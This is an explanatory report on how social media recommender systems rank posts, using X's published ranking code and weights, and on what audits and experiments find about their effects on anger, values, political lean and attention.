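# How recommender systems affect attention, exposure and judgement

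## What recommender systems are and how their effects are measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to view in full. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, and streaming services use them to suggest films. Social media and video platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X use them to arrange the feed, the continuous list of posts or videos that people scroll through. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, scores each on the user's predicted response, and puts the highest-scoring ones first. Users can't scroll through millions of posts, so the order determines which ones they see.

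Early social feeds needed little algorithmic selection. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, so the only selection is the user's choice of whom to follow. X has offered both a chronological "Following" tab and an algorithmic "For You" tab, which is one reason so much of the research concerns X.

### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Some of the best public figures on the change come from an antitrust case. The US Federal Trade Commission had accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of monopolising the market for apps people use to keep up with friends. In November 2025 the judge ruled for Meta, largely because people no longer use the apps mainly for that. Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia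 in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). In two years these shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Instagram users now spend most of their time on Reels, short videos by strangers that an algorithm picks. TikTok users spend over 70% of their time in the algorithmic For You feed.

The court attributed the changes in feeds only partly to better ranking software. Smartphone ownership in the US rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. People moved their personal news into group chats, and their friend lists filled up with half-forgotten acquaintances. TikTok reached the US in 2018, and Meta copied its format with Reels from 2020. People also posted less in public, so Instagram was running out of friends' posts to show, according to an internal company presentation. This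 evidence comes largely from Meta's own records and executives, and Meta's legal position benefited from similarities to TikTok. Still, it suggests that the algorithm isn't responsible for every change in a feed.

Many people also get news from the same feeds. Atske (2026), in *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults from August 2026, in which 59% said they get news from social media at least sometimes, including 26% who said often. Facebook is the most common source, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there, followed by YouTube with 34%. TikTok's share rose from 3% in 2020 to 20%. Among adults under 30, 39% regularly get news on TikTok, compared with 4% of those 65 and over.

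### The terms of measurement

Exposure means what appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads or believes it. Engagement is measurable behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how much engagement a model predicts they will get.

Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets under some ranking compared with a stated baseline, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compares what X shows an account under For You with what it shows the same account under Following, which is chronological. This is the usual baseline, but it isn't neutral. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that people follow accounts the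 algorithm has shown them and keep following them after switching it off. The Following feed therefore reflects some of the algorithm's past influence, which a comparison between the two feeds doesn't measure.

Stated preferences are what users say they want, and revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want. In surveys, Meta's users say they want more posts from friends. Yet when Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, the time they spent on the app barely changed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took this as a sign of what users really want. That inference is weaker than it looks, because users who saw more posts from friends may have been happier with their time on the app even if they did not spend longer there.

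Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the opposing one. It differs from disagreement about policy because someone can come to dislike the other side more without changing any of their opinions on policy.

### Four causes that arrive together

People who say that "the algorithm" has done something to them may mean the ranking, the short-video format, the time spent, or the content of the posts, and the remedies differ. If short clips themselves wear down concentration, a chronological feed of them would too. If the problem is hours of use, limiting use would help regardless of the ranking. A hostile post may anger people just as much when a friend sends it directly, in which case the algorithm affects only how many people see it.

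The effects of algorithmic curation and short video are hard to separate because platforms moved to both in the same years, as Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. Experiments often combine them too. Meta withheld Reels from a control group of Instagram users and found that those who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app. But Reels introduced a new format, videos from strangers and a different way of choosing them all at once, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed to the increase.

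Switching between X's two tabs changes which accounts appear as well as their order. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, people who moved to the algorithmic feed also became more engaged with the platform, so any later change in their opinions could come from seeing different posts or from seeing more of them. Content can also affect how long people spend on a platform. Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent 7% longer on the site.

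### How researchers study feeds

An audit examines what a platform's algorithm shows, often by using automated accounts known as sock puppets. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of these accounts on TikTok. One account was the control, and the other differed in one respect, such as its location or whether it liked videos on a chosen topic. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Even identical accounts receive somewhat different videos, so the researchers first measured this noise and then looked for larger differences.

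These audits repeated earlier ones after more than three years, and the earlier findings did not replicate well. Watching a video for longer now had the strongest influence on recommendations, whereas one of the earlier studies had found that following an account did. But data later obtained from TikTok suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows, and the follow button seemed not to work on the website even for ordinary accounts. Using a different evaluation metric could also completely change the conclusions. An audit is therefore best read as a description of one platform at one time, under one set-up.

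Sock puppets are also simpler than people. In *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, each simulated teenager had a single interest, and the main data collection covered four topics, one location and ten days. Morosini and colleagues tried to get closer to real behaviour by having a language model run 1,120 accounts on X, each with one of 14 personas built from census and survey data. They kept the persona fixed while changing the age, gender or location visible to X, which let them separate the platform's response to those attributes from its response to the user's behaviour. Even a lifelike account has no mood or opinion to change, so these audits measure only exposure.

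Donated data come from real users, who download their own history from a platform and give it to researchers. The main weakness is that the people who donate may not be typical users. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites research in which about 80% of people said they would donate but only about a third of those managed to, leaving roughly a quarter of the original group. People who trusted researchers more were more likely to finish. A donated history also records only the ranking the user received, so researchers can't see what a different ranking would have shown. Platforms' official research interfaces don't solve these problems, because they return posts without revealing how the algorithm treated them, and some posts are no longer available. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what sock puppets had seen on TikTok in 2024 with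 what the interface returned in spring 2025, and found that deletions and moderation had removed part of the record.

Platforms can run the strongest experiments because they can randomly assign users to different rankings on every device and draw on the full inventory, meaning all the posts eligible for a user's feed. They run these experiments, known as A/B tests, constantly. Companies choose what to test and what to publish, so outsiders seldom learn the results. The Reels figure became public through testimony at trial.

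Independent re-ranking experiments use a browser extension to change a feed without the platform's cooperation. The extension intercepts posts before they reach the user's screen, scores them and reorders them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its main constraint, which is that the extension normally works with posts the platform has already selected. If the platform selects for engagement, the researcher may have only high-engagement posts to move up. Extensions also miss phone apps, where most social media use takes place, and participants drop out. In the largest such trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 17,095 people installed the extension. The 9,386 who kept it for at least a week became the sample, and 3,739 people answered the final survey. The team found no sign that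 dropout differed between groups, which supports the comparison between them, but the people who stayed may still not be typical of everyone else.

Surveys are hard to replace because click logs don't reliably show people's opinions or well-being. But the answers can reflect things other than the feed. Meta regularly asks users whether its apps care about them, and the scores rose after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced large gifts to charity. The scores also differ between countries where the apps are identical. A survey that only links heavy use to low mood also can't show which came first. In most of the better experiments, researchers assign feeds at random, record what appears in them and then survey the participants.

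### Reading an effect size

Studies report results in several units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Gauthier and colleagues studied people who began on X's chronological feed. Of those assigned to stay on it, 76.8% used X at least as much as before, compared with 82.1% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed. They put the difference at 5.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 9.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a very small effect to one nearly twice the estimate. The same result can also be reported as a 7% rise in the share of people who kept up their use, or a fall of more than a fifth in the share who cut back. These figures compare people by the feed they were assigned. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to it, so the effect on those who did is probably somewhat larger.

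Researchers use standard deviations (SDs) to compare results across scales that have no natural unit. The SD measures how widely people's scores vary; on a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Stray and colleagues report that their altered feeds lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. On a bell curve, that moves the average person about one percentile, from the 50th to the 49th.

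Part of that index uses a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. In the trial the gap shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt warmer towards the other side and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The average gap in the United States has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the trial reversed about two and a half years of widening. The effect is small compared with other attempts to reduce polarization, which average 5.4 degrees in a recent meta-analysis, although most of those were one-off interventions whose effects may not last. An average change of 1.5 degrees could also be a slight shift in everybody or a 15-degree shift in one person out of ten.

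### When everyone's feed changes

These numbers measure what happens when some people's feeds change and everyone else's stay the same. A platform-wide change can have different effects because users respond to each other. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a Facebook experiment that let users announce they had voted and see which friends had done so. The experiment produced 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through effects that passed between friends. The total was more than five times what a comparison of individuals would have found.

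A simple model shows how a trial can miss this. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, treats the amount each user posts as a baseline, plus a direct effect of the new feature (call it Δ), plus a response to friends' posts. Suppose every user has d friends and each post by a friend prompts ν further posts. If the platform gives everyone the feature, the extra posts prompt more posts, which prompt more again, and average posting rises by

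Δ / (1 − νd).

If a random half of users get the feature, both halves have, on average, the same mix of friends with and without it. The response to friends therefore nearly cancels out when the halves are compared, and the test measures little more than Δ. When νd is 0.5, a full launch would have twice the effect the test found. The gap between the test result and the effect of a full launch grows without limit as νd approaches 1.

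LinkedIn tested an experimental feed that lowered engagement by 5% among the people who received it but raised their likes, comments and reshares by 16%. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) describes a later test in which the company left one group's feeds alone and changed only their contacts' feeds. Members of that group engaged 3.1% more. An ordinary A/B test would have detected the 5% drop but not this increase.

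One answer is to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same condition. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reported that this design captured more of these indirect effects than tests on single users had. It needs the platform's cooperation, since a browser extension cannot change the feeds of entire groups. It also misses some of the response from creators, who have much more reason to change their style when the ranking changes for all their viewers than when it changes for a few thousand. Stray and colleagues expect such responses to increase the benefit of their rankings, which is plausible, but their trial could not test it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that feedback can also dampen or reverse an effect, so researchers cannot simply scale up the result of an individual trial.

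Past exposure can also hide an algorithm's effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time users to stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly drop, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Experiments that take a feed algorithm away from people who have used it for years could miss its effects in the same way. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on shifted some political opinions, while switching it off for people already used to it had no comparable effect.

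## How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

Most large platforms rank posts in much the same way. They predict several possible user responses to each candidate post, combine the predictions into one number, and then filter and rearrange the results. They also record what the user does and use it as training data for later predictions. X is the easiest case to study because the company has published much of its code. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the code, describes the system as of May 2026. An August release added the numbers that control the ranking.

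### Gathering candidates

X draws posts from two main sources. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. It converts the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each post into another. To compare a user with a post, Phoenix multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. This arithmetic is fast enough to run on a very large pool of posts while the user waits, which a full ranking model couldn't do.

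*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that a few thousand candidates reach the next stage, 50 survive scoring and 35 appear in the feed. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that later checks remove. Most exclusion therefore happens in the first step, a search that takes little compute, and any post it misses is never scored.

### Predicting what the user will do

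For each candidate post, the ranking model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions. xAI lists 15, including liking, replying, sharing, watching a video, muting the author and reporting the post. The model uses the sequence of the user's past actions to make these estimates. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and xAI adapted it from its language model Grok-1.

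The model can't compare candidate posts with each other when it makes its predictions, so a post gets the same prediction whichever other posts are in the batch. This lets X store the results. Someone who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed drawn from the same scored pool, which is one reason it can look familiar.

Twitter's 2023 model relied more on inputs that engineers had designed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) rebuilt a small version of it using 18 facts about the account, the tweet and the time of day. For each action the network produces a raw number f, which a logistic function turns into a probability:

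p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A raw number of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and −4 gives about 1.8%. xAI reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the new system. Those features were inputs to the predictions, and people still decide how much each prediction counts.

Other companies have gone further with transformers. In 2025 Google engineers described PLUM, which adapts a pre-trained language model to recommend YouTube videos. They gave each video a short code and trained the model to generate the codes of videos a user might want. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou built OneRec, a model that generates a list of videos in one stage instead of searching and ranking separately. Kuaishou's engineers still had to specify which user responses the model should aim for.

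### The scoring formula

The standard way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

Score = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this user will take action k, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action. In 2023 Twitter published weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply (Landian News, *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*). In an early analysis, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, apparently because it used the first version of a file that Twitter soon changed.

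Suppose one post has a 5% chance of a like from a particular user and a 0.2% chance of a reply. Leaving out all other actions, its score is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.025 + 0.027 = 0.052.

A second post has a 2% chance of each:

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28.

The second post is less than half as likely to get a like, but it scores more than five times as high. The formula doesn't distinguish a friendly reply from an angry one, and Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how people often engage with posts they disagree with.

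A post's exposure doesn't rise in proportion to its score. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that. Doubling the score of a post that already ranks first doesn't change its position, while the same boost could lift another post past hundreds of others with similar scores.

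### What platforms have optimised

The formula works with almost any goal, so the choice of goal matters a great deal. YouTube used to reward clicks, which favoured videos with misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it moved to watch time. Its engineers explained in 2016 how they built this into the ranking model: they trained it to predict clicks, but weighted each clicked video by the number of seconds the user watched. The odds that such a model learns are roughly

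total seconds watched / number of displays without a click.

Dividing a video's total watch time by the number of displays without a click comes close to the average watch time per display when clicks are rare. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people click, each watching for 300 seconds, the result is 6,000 / 980, or about 6.1. A clickbait video shown equally often might attract 60 clicks but hold each viewer for only 30 seconds. Its result is 1,800 / 940, or about 1.9, so it scores lower despite getting more clicks. But watch time is biased towards long videos, which have more seconds to watch than a short one that answers the question. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers whether they were satisfied.

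In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 showed that the company did this by assigning points to interactions. A like earned one point, a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Comments were easy to count, but a long one could be part of a warm conversation or a bitter argument.

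TikTok's formula resembles the others. According to an internal document that The New York Times described in 2021, it combined predicted likes and comments with expected playing time and the chance that a user would play the video at all. TikTok had said publicly in 2020 that finishing a longer video was a strong sign of interest. Consistent with this, the audit by Mosnar and colleagues found that watching time influenced TikTok's recommendations most.

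Viewing time is useful to a platform partly because it can be measured for almost every post on the screen. Most people scroll past most posts without liking, sharing or replying, so a model trained only on those actions would have little data on users who rarely take them. On a full-screen video app, each swipe shows how long the viewer watched the last clip.

Dwelling, or pausing on a post while scrolling, is hard to interpret because people also stop to look at things they dislike or don't understand. Narayanan was glad that Twitter's 2023 formula didn't seem to predict it. He argued that optimising for dwelling would promote content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share it. The formula did include video playback, but with a weight of only 0.005.

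### X's weights in 2026

X has since added viewing time. The table compares some of the 2023 weights with those in the August 2026 code, as listed in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Visit to the author's profile | 12 | 0 |
| Copying the link | not in formula | 20 |
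| Each second of viewing | not in formula | 0.004 |

The model multiplies the small weight on viewing time by the number of seconds it expects someone to watch. Ten expected seconds add 0.04 to the score, while a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025. This comparison is rough because X may rescale its predictions before combining them, but viewing time may still count for more than its small weight suggests.

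Under the August weights, the two posts in the earlier example would score 0.035 and 0.11. The post that attracts replies still scores higher, but by a factor of about three instead of more than five. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that X values an action highly. People rarely copy links, so the prediction for that action needs a large weight to affect the score.

Negative weights work the same way. The weight for reporting a post, −234, is multiplied by the chance that this particular viewer will report it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds. The weight had led people to claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's engineers added a correction to the code the next day, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying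 a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab.

A small chance of a report can still decide where an individual post ranks. If the post that scored 0.11 also had a 0.05% chance of being reported, its score would fall by 0.117 to below zero, and X would place it behind every post with a positive score.

Antipov notes that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached the person in their home feed, so people who open a post through a group-chat link and report it together to bury it shouldn't have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that mass reports could still affect moderation or other systems outside the ranking formula.

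X changes these numbers often. Mick, a content creator who uses AI to help read each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the like weight had risen to 0.708 and the "not interested" weight had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick presents the second change as a harsher penalty, which it is relative to copying a link, whose weight stayed at 20. Relative to likes, the penalty became slightly milder, because one "not interested" offset about 86 likes in August and about 79 in December.

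X changed a ranking weight to reduce "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on X that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, 404 Media (2026) reported. The change favoured posts from friends that the user was likely to answer. Bier called it a 15x boost and credited it with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the August code, the change adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. Outsiders can check that figure, but they can't confirm the effect on ragebait from the code.

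### Filtering and mixing

Sorting by score alone would produce an odd feed, with several posts in a row from one prolific author. X therefore reduces the score of each further post by the same person. In the August settings, the multiplier for a post that follows n others by its author is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ.

The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Another step penalises posts that resemble each other, which adds variety but gives up some predicted engagement.

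A feed filters posts both before and after scoring them. The early filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts containing muted words and posts by blocked authors. The later filters check for spam, violence and other restricted material, and they are stricter with authors the user doesn't follow. Wrongly hiding a recommendation matters less than wrongly hiding a post the user asked for. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X skips when the user follows the author, so the same post can reach an author's followers and be hidden from everyone else. X also moves some posts so that ads appear only beside material it considers safe for brands.

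### Learning from the response

Each time the system shows a post, it records the user, the post, the prediction and what happened as a new training example. If the model predicted a 2% chance of a reply and the user replied, training adjusts the model to give similar cases a higher chance. The feed can also affect users in ways that shape the next round of data, and this feedback becomes important over longer periods.

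This record has a built-in distortion called position bias. People see the top of a feed more often than the bottom, so a post can collect clicks simply because the system put it first. A common way to model this is

P(click) = P(user notices the post) × P(click, once noticed).

Suppose two posts are each displayed 1,000 times, one in first place and one in tenth. The first gets 100 clicks and the other gets 45. If 80% of users notice the post in first place and only 30% notice the one in tenth, then 12.5% of those who notice the first post click on it, compared with 15% for the other. A model that ignored position would treat the first post as more than twice as appealing and keep promoting it, and the clicks it gained from being in first place would appear to confirm that choice.

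To estimate how much a post's position affects people's responses to it, a platform can swap posts at random for a small share of users. In 2019, YouTube's engineers described another method, in which they gave position to a small side network during training to capture the effect of placement separately, then left position out when ranking videos for users. Both methods depend on assumptions about the effect of position, which may vary. For example, people may notice the tenth post more often on a quiet day, or skip everything below an upsetting post.

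Correcting for position doesn't help with posts that nobody has seen. To learn about those, the system has to show some of them without knowing whether they will appeal, which is called exploration. Some users get a worse feed for a while as a result. X's August code could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place. By December, according to Mick, the limit had risen to 50,000 followers, and X tried such posts only on people who read the language they were written in.

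The code also contains a more systematic method for trying new posts, which X had switched off by default in August. For each new post, the method picks a random like rate from the range consistent with the post's data so far, then shows the post with the highest rate. A post with no likes after ten views might still be popular, so the method sometimes shows it again, but it almost never does so after a thousand views without a like.

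An exploratory post in 16th place has a modest chance of being seen. The average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today, so someone who opens the app several times a day may rarely scroll that far.

### What the public code leaves out

Before Twitter's first release in 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that any interested person could work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (*A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026). The release fell well short of that. Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the company could run the system on a real user. It also left out most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts. The scoring weights came in a separate file because engineers change them too often to keep them in the main code.

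PPC Land reported that Musk promised in January 2026 to publish updates every four weeks. The May version included a small trained model that outsiders could run, but it omitted the scoring weights. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, Roberg found more than sixty named settings whose values were missing. The August release supplied them and made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

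That is an improvement, and it lets outsiders check many claims about the ranking. But according to *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, X still keeps private the live model's learned parameters, the ad auction and the way it compiles each user's history. The instructions given to Grox, the service that classifies posts, are also private. Without the live model, an outsider has the right weights but cannot obtain the probabilities they multiply.

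The missing instructions also matter more as X relies on AI to judge content. In November X began labelling posts that seem to fish for replies. According to its description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's score. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active, because the final setting that turns it on isn't in the public code. Outsiders also can't see exactly what the classifier treats as fishing for replies, although that judgement could remove the largest part of a post's score.

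An expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute has asked platforms to disclose their input data, their scoring weights and the metrics they use to judge results. The institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that companies currently reward product teams for short-term gains in use. X has now published its weights, but readers can't tell from a weight of 5 on replies which alternatives the company tested, or whether it chose 5 because users were happier or because they stayed longer.

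## Which posts engagement ranking promotes

A formula that rewards replies should favour posts people want to argue with, but the formula's weights alone don't show how much the ranking changes what people see. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this effect was much stronger than the effect of emotional language. Such posts could reach many people because the algorithm promotes them or because users chose to follow the accounts that write them. Comparing each person's ranked feed with their chronological one helps to separate these explanations.

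### Anger and hostility on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. For political tweets, they also rated the author's hostility towards the opposing side and their own feelings about each side after reading.

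The table gives the ranked feed's difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations, as Milli and colleagues report it.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---:|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
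| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |

The largest effect is on anger, at 0.47 SD. On a bell curve, that would move the average tweet from the 50th percentile for anger to the 68th. The two feeds had an average of 2.35 tweets in common, which narrows the gap between their averages. Among tweets that appeared in only one feed, the gap in anger must have been about 0.6 SD.

Readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness, in response to the ranked feed. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked a strong reaction of any kind.

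Across all subjects, people said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted its political tweets less. So the evidence that engagement differs from stated preference is strongest for politics, and much weaker for sport, jokes or friends' news.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person by choosing the collected tweets that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed. But it may have reinforced people's existing views, because they tended to prefer political tweets they agreed with. Hostility can fall in such a feed because insults aimed at the reader's side disappear, even if insults aimed at the other side stay. Ranking posts this way could therefore make users less angry but more isolated from opposing opinions.

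This third feed was a reconstruction that nobody scrolled through. It could include only tweets from the two existing feeds, so ranking all of Twitter by what people wanted might produce a quite different feed.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users overall. The survey covered only the top ten tweets, although the results held when the researchers used the top five. The study also took place during an unusual fortnight, when the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had built a special system to show people Elon Musk's tweets first. The general pattern probably doesn't depend on this, since Milli and colleagues cite a separate audit of Twitter, by Bouchaud and colleagues, that also found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed.

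### What X promotes and what its users value

People can dislike angry posts and still think them important, so a second audit measured users' values. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, matching the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Each person completed a questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, security and hedonism. A browser extension collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

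The researchers examined which posts from accounts the user followed were promoted into For You by the algorithm. They excluded posts by strangers, which make up much of that feed. The algorithm favoured posts expressing what Schwartz calls conservation values, which include tradition, security and following rules. It held back posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for people in general. It also held back posts expressing self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, so it didn't simply promote selfish values over generous ones.

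To compare the feed with its users, the researchers ranked 19 values by their importance to each person and by how strongly the algorithm promoted them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with people's own values, so people tend to follow accounts that share their priorities. The correlation for the algorithm's promotion of those posts was −0.15, so the algorithm had a weak tendency to promote values that users considered less important, although it is meant to find what they care about.

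The researchers then looked for an explanation in participants' behavior. The next table shows the correlations for the posts that participants reposted, liked and replied to over 24 hours, along with those for the algorithm.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promotion by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Promotion, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |

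People reposted and liked posts that fitted their values, but their replies had little relation to those values, and among Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but at the time X's formula gave them far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a Democrat argues with an objectionable post, and the algorithm counts the reply as interest and shows them more such posts. Republicans would be less prone to this because the posts they reply to are closer to their values.

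Likes and reposts made up most of the engagement, and both went mainly to posts in line with people's values. The table therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, in Stanford HAI's account of the study, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The loop is also less certain than the misalignment. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The promotion scores come from a model fitted across all the participants, so they describe the ranking's general tendency better than what X had learned about any one person. The party gap could also have a simpler explanation. If the algorithm promotes tradition and security for everyone, it will suit Republicans better because they tend to rank those values higher. The researchers call for an experiment to test their mechanism. X has since changed how it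 treats replies, so even if the loop operated in 2024, it may be weaker now.

Participants underestimated the mismatch between their own values and those X promoted. Both Democrats and Republicans thought the two had a weak positive relation, though Democrats thought it was weaker.

Ranking by stated values might correct the problem, and the team has built a browser extension that does this. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested similar controls in experiments with 141 and 250 people, who built feeds that reflected their chosen values and were ordered very differently from the engagement-based feed. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", where people see only posts that share their priorities. Epstein also guessed, while admitting to having no data, that many people would ask for a varied feed if they thought about it. In the Twitter audit, people's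 answers about individual political tweets suggested that they did not want one, though they may want variety in general and still reject most of the posts that would provide it.

### Political lean

The largest study of whether ranking favours one political side came from inside Twitter. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed, and this group later included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used this group to measure how ranking changed the reach of tweets by elected politicians in seven countries. In six of them, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it raised the reach of Conservatives' tweets by 167% and of Liberals' tweets by 43%. The study found no evidence that ranking favoured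 the far left or far right over moderates, and it could not explain why the right did better.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any outside audit. But it dates from before Musk bought the company, and X has since replaced the ranking model. Researchers have had to do later studies without the company's help.

During the 2024 US presidential race, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi ran 323 audits of TikTok over 27 weeks. They trained automated accounts on Democratic or Republican videos and recorded what TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the videos' likes, views and shares. It came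 mainly from videos that attacked the other party.

Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts on X for six weeks around the same election. New accounts with no political history saw more right-leaning posts than left-leaning ones. Accounts that already leaned left or right saw more of their own side and less of the other. Differences in method could explain why this seems to conflict with Epstein and colleagues' finding that X gives Democrats posts that clash with their values. Ye and colleagues classified authors by political side, while Epstein and colleagues classified posts by the values they expressed, and a left-leaning author can still post about security or rules. The automated accounts also didn't get angry and argue, so they couldn't set off the loop that Epstein and colleagues propose.

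Shortly before Germany's election in February 2025, the campaign group Global Witness created a few test accounts that followed the four largest parties and their leaders. Of the partisan posts they were shown from accounts they didn't follow, 78% on TikTok and 64% on X supported the far-right AfD. These percentages are rough because the test used so few accounts.

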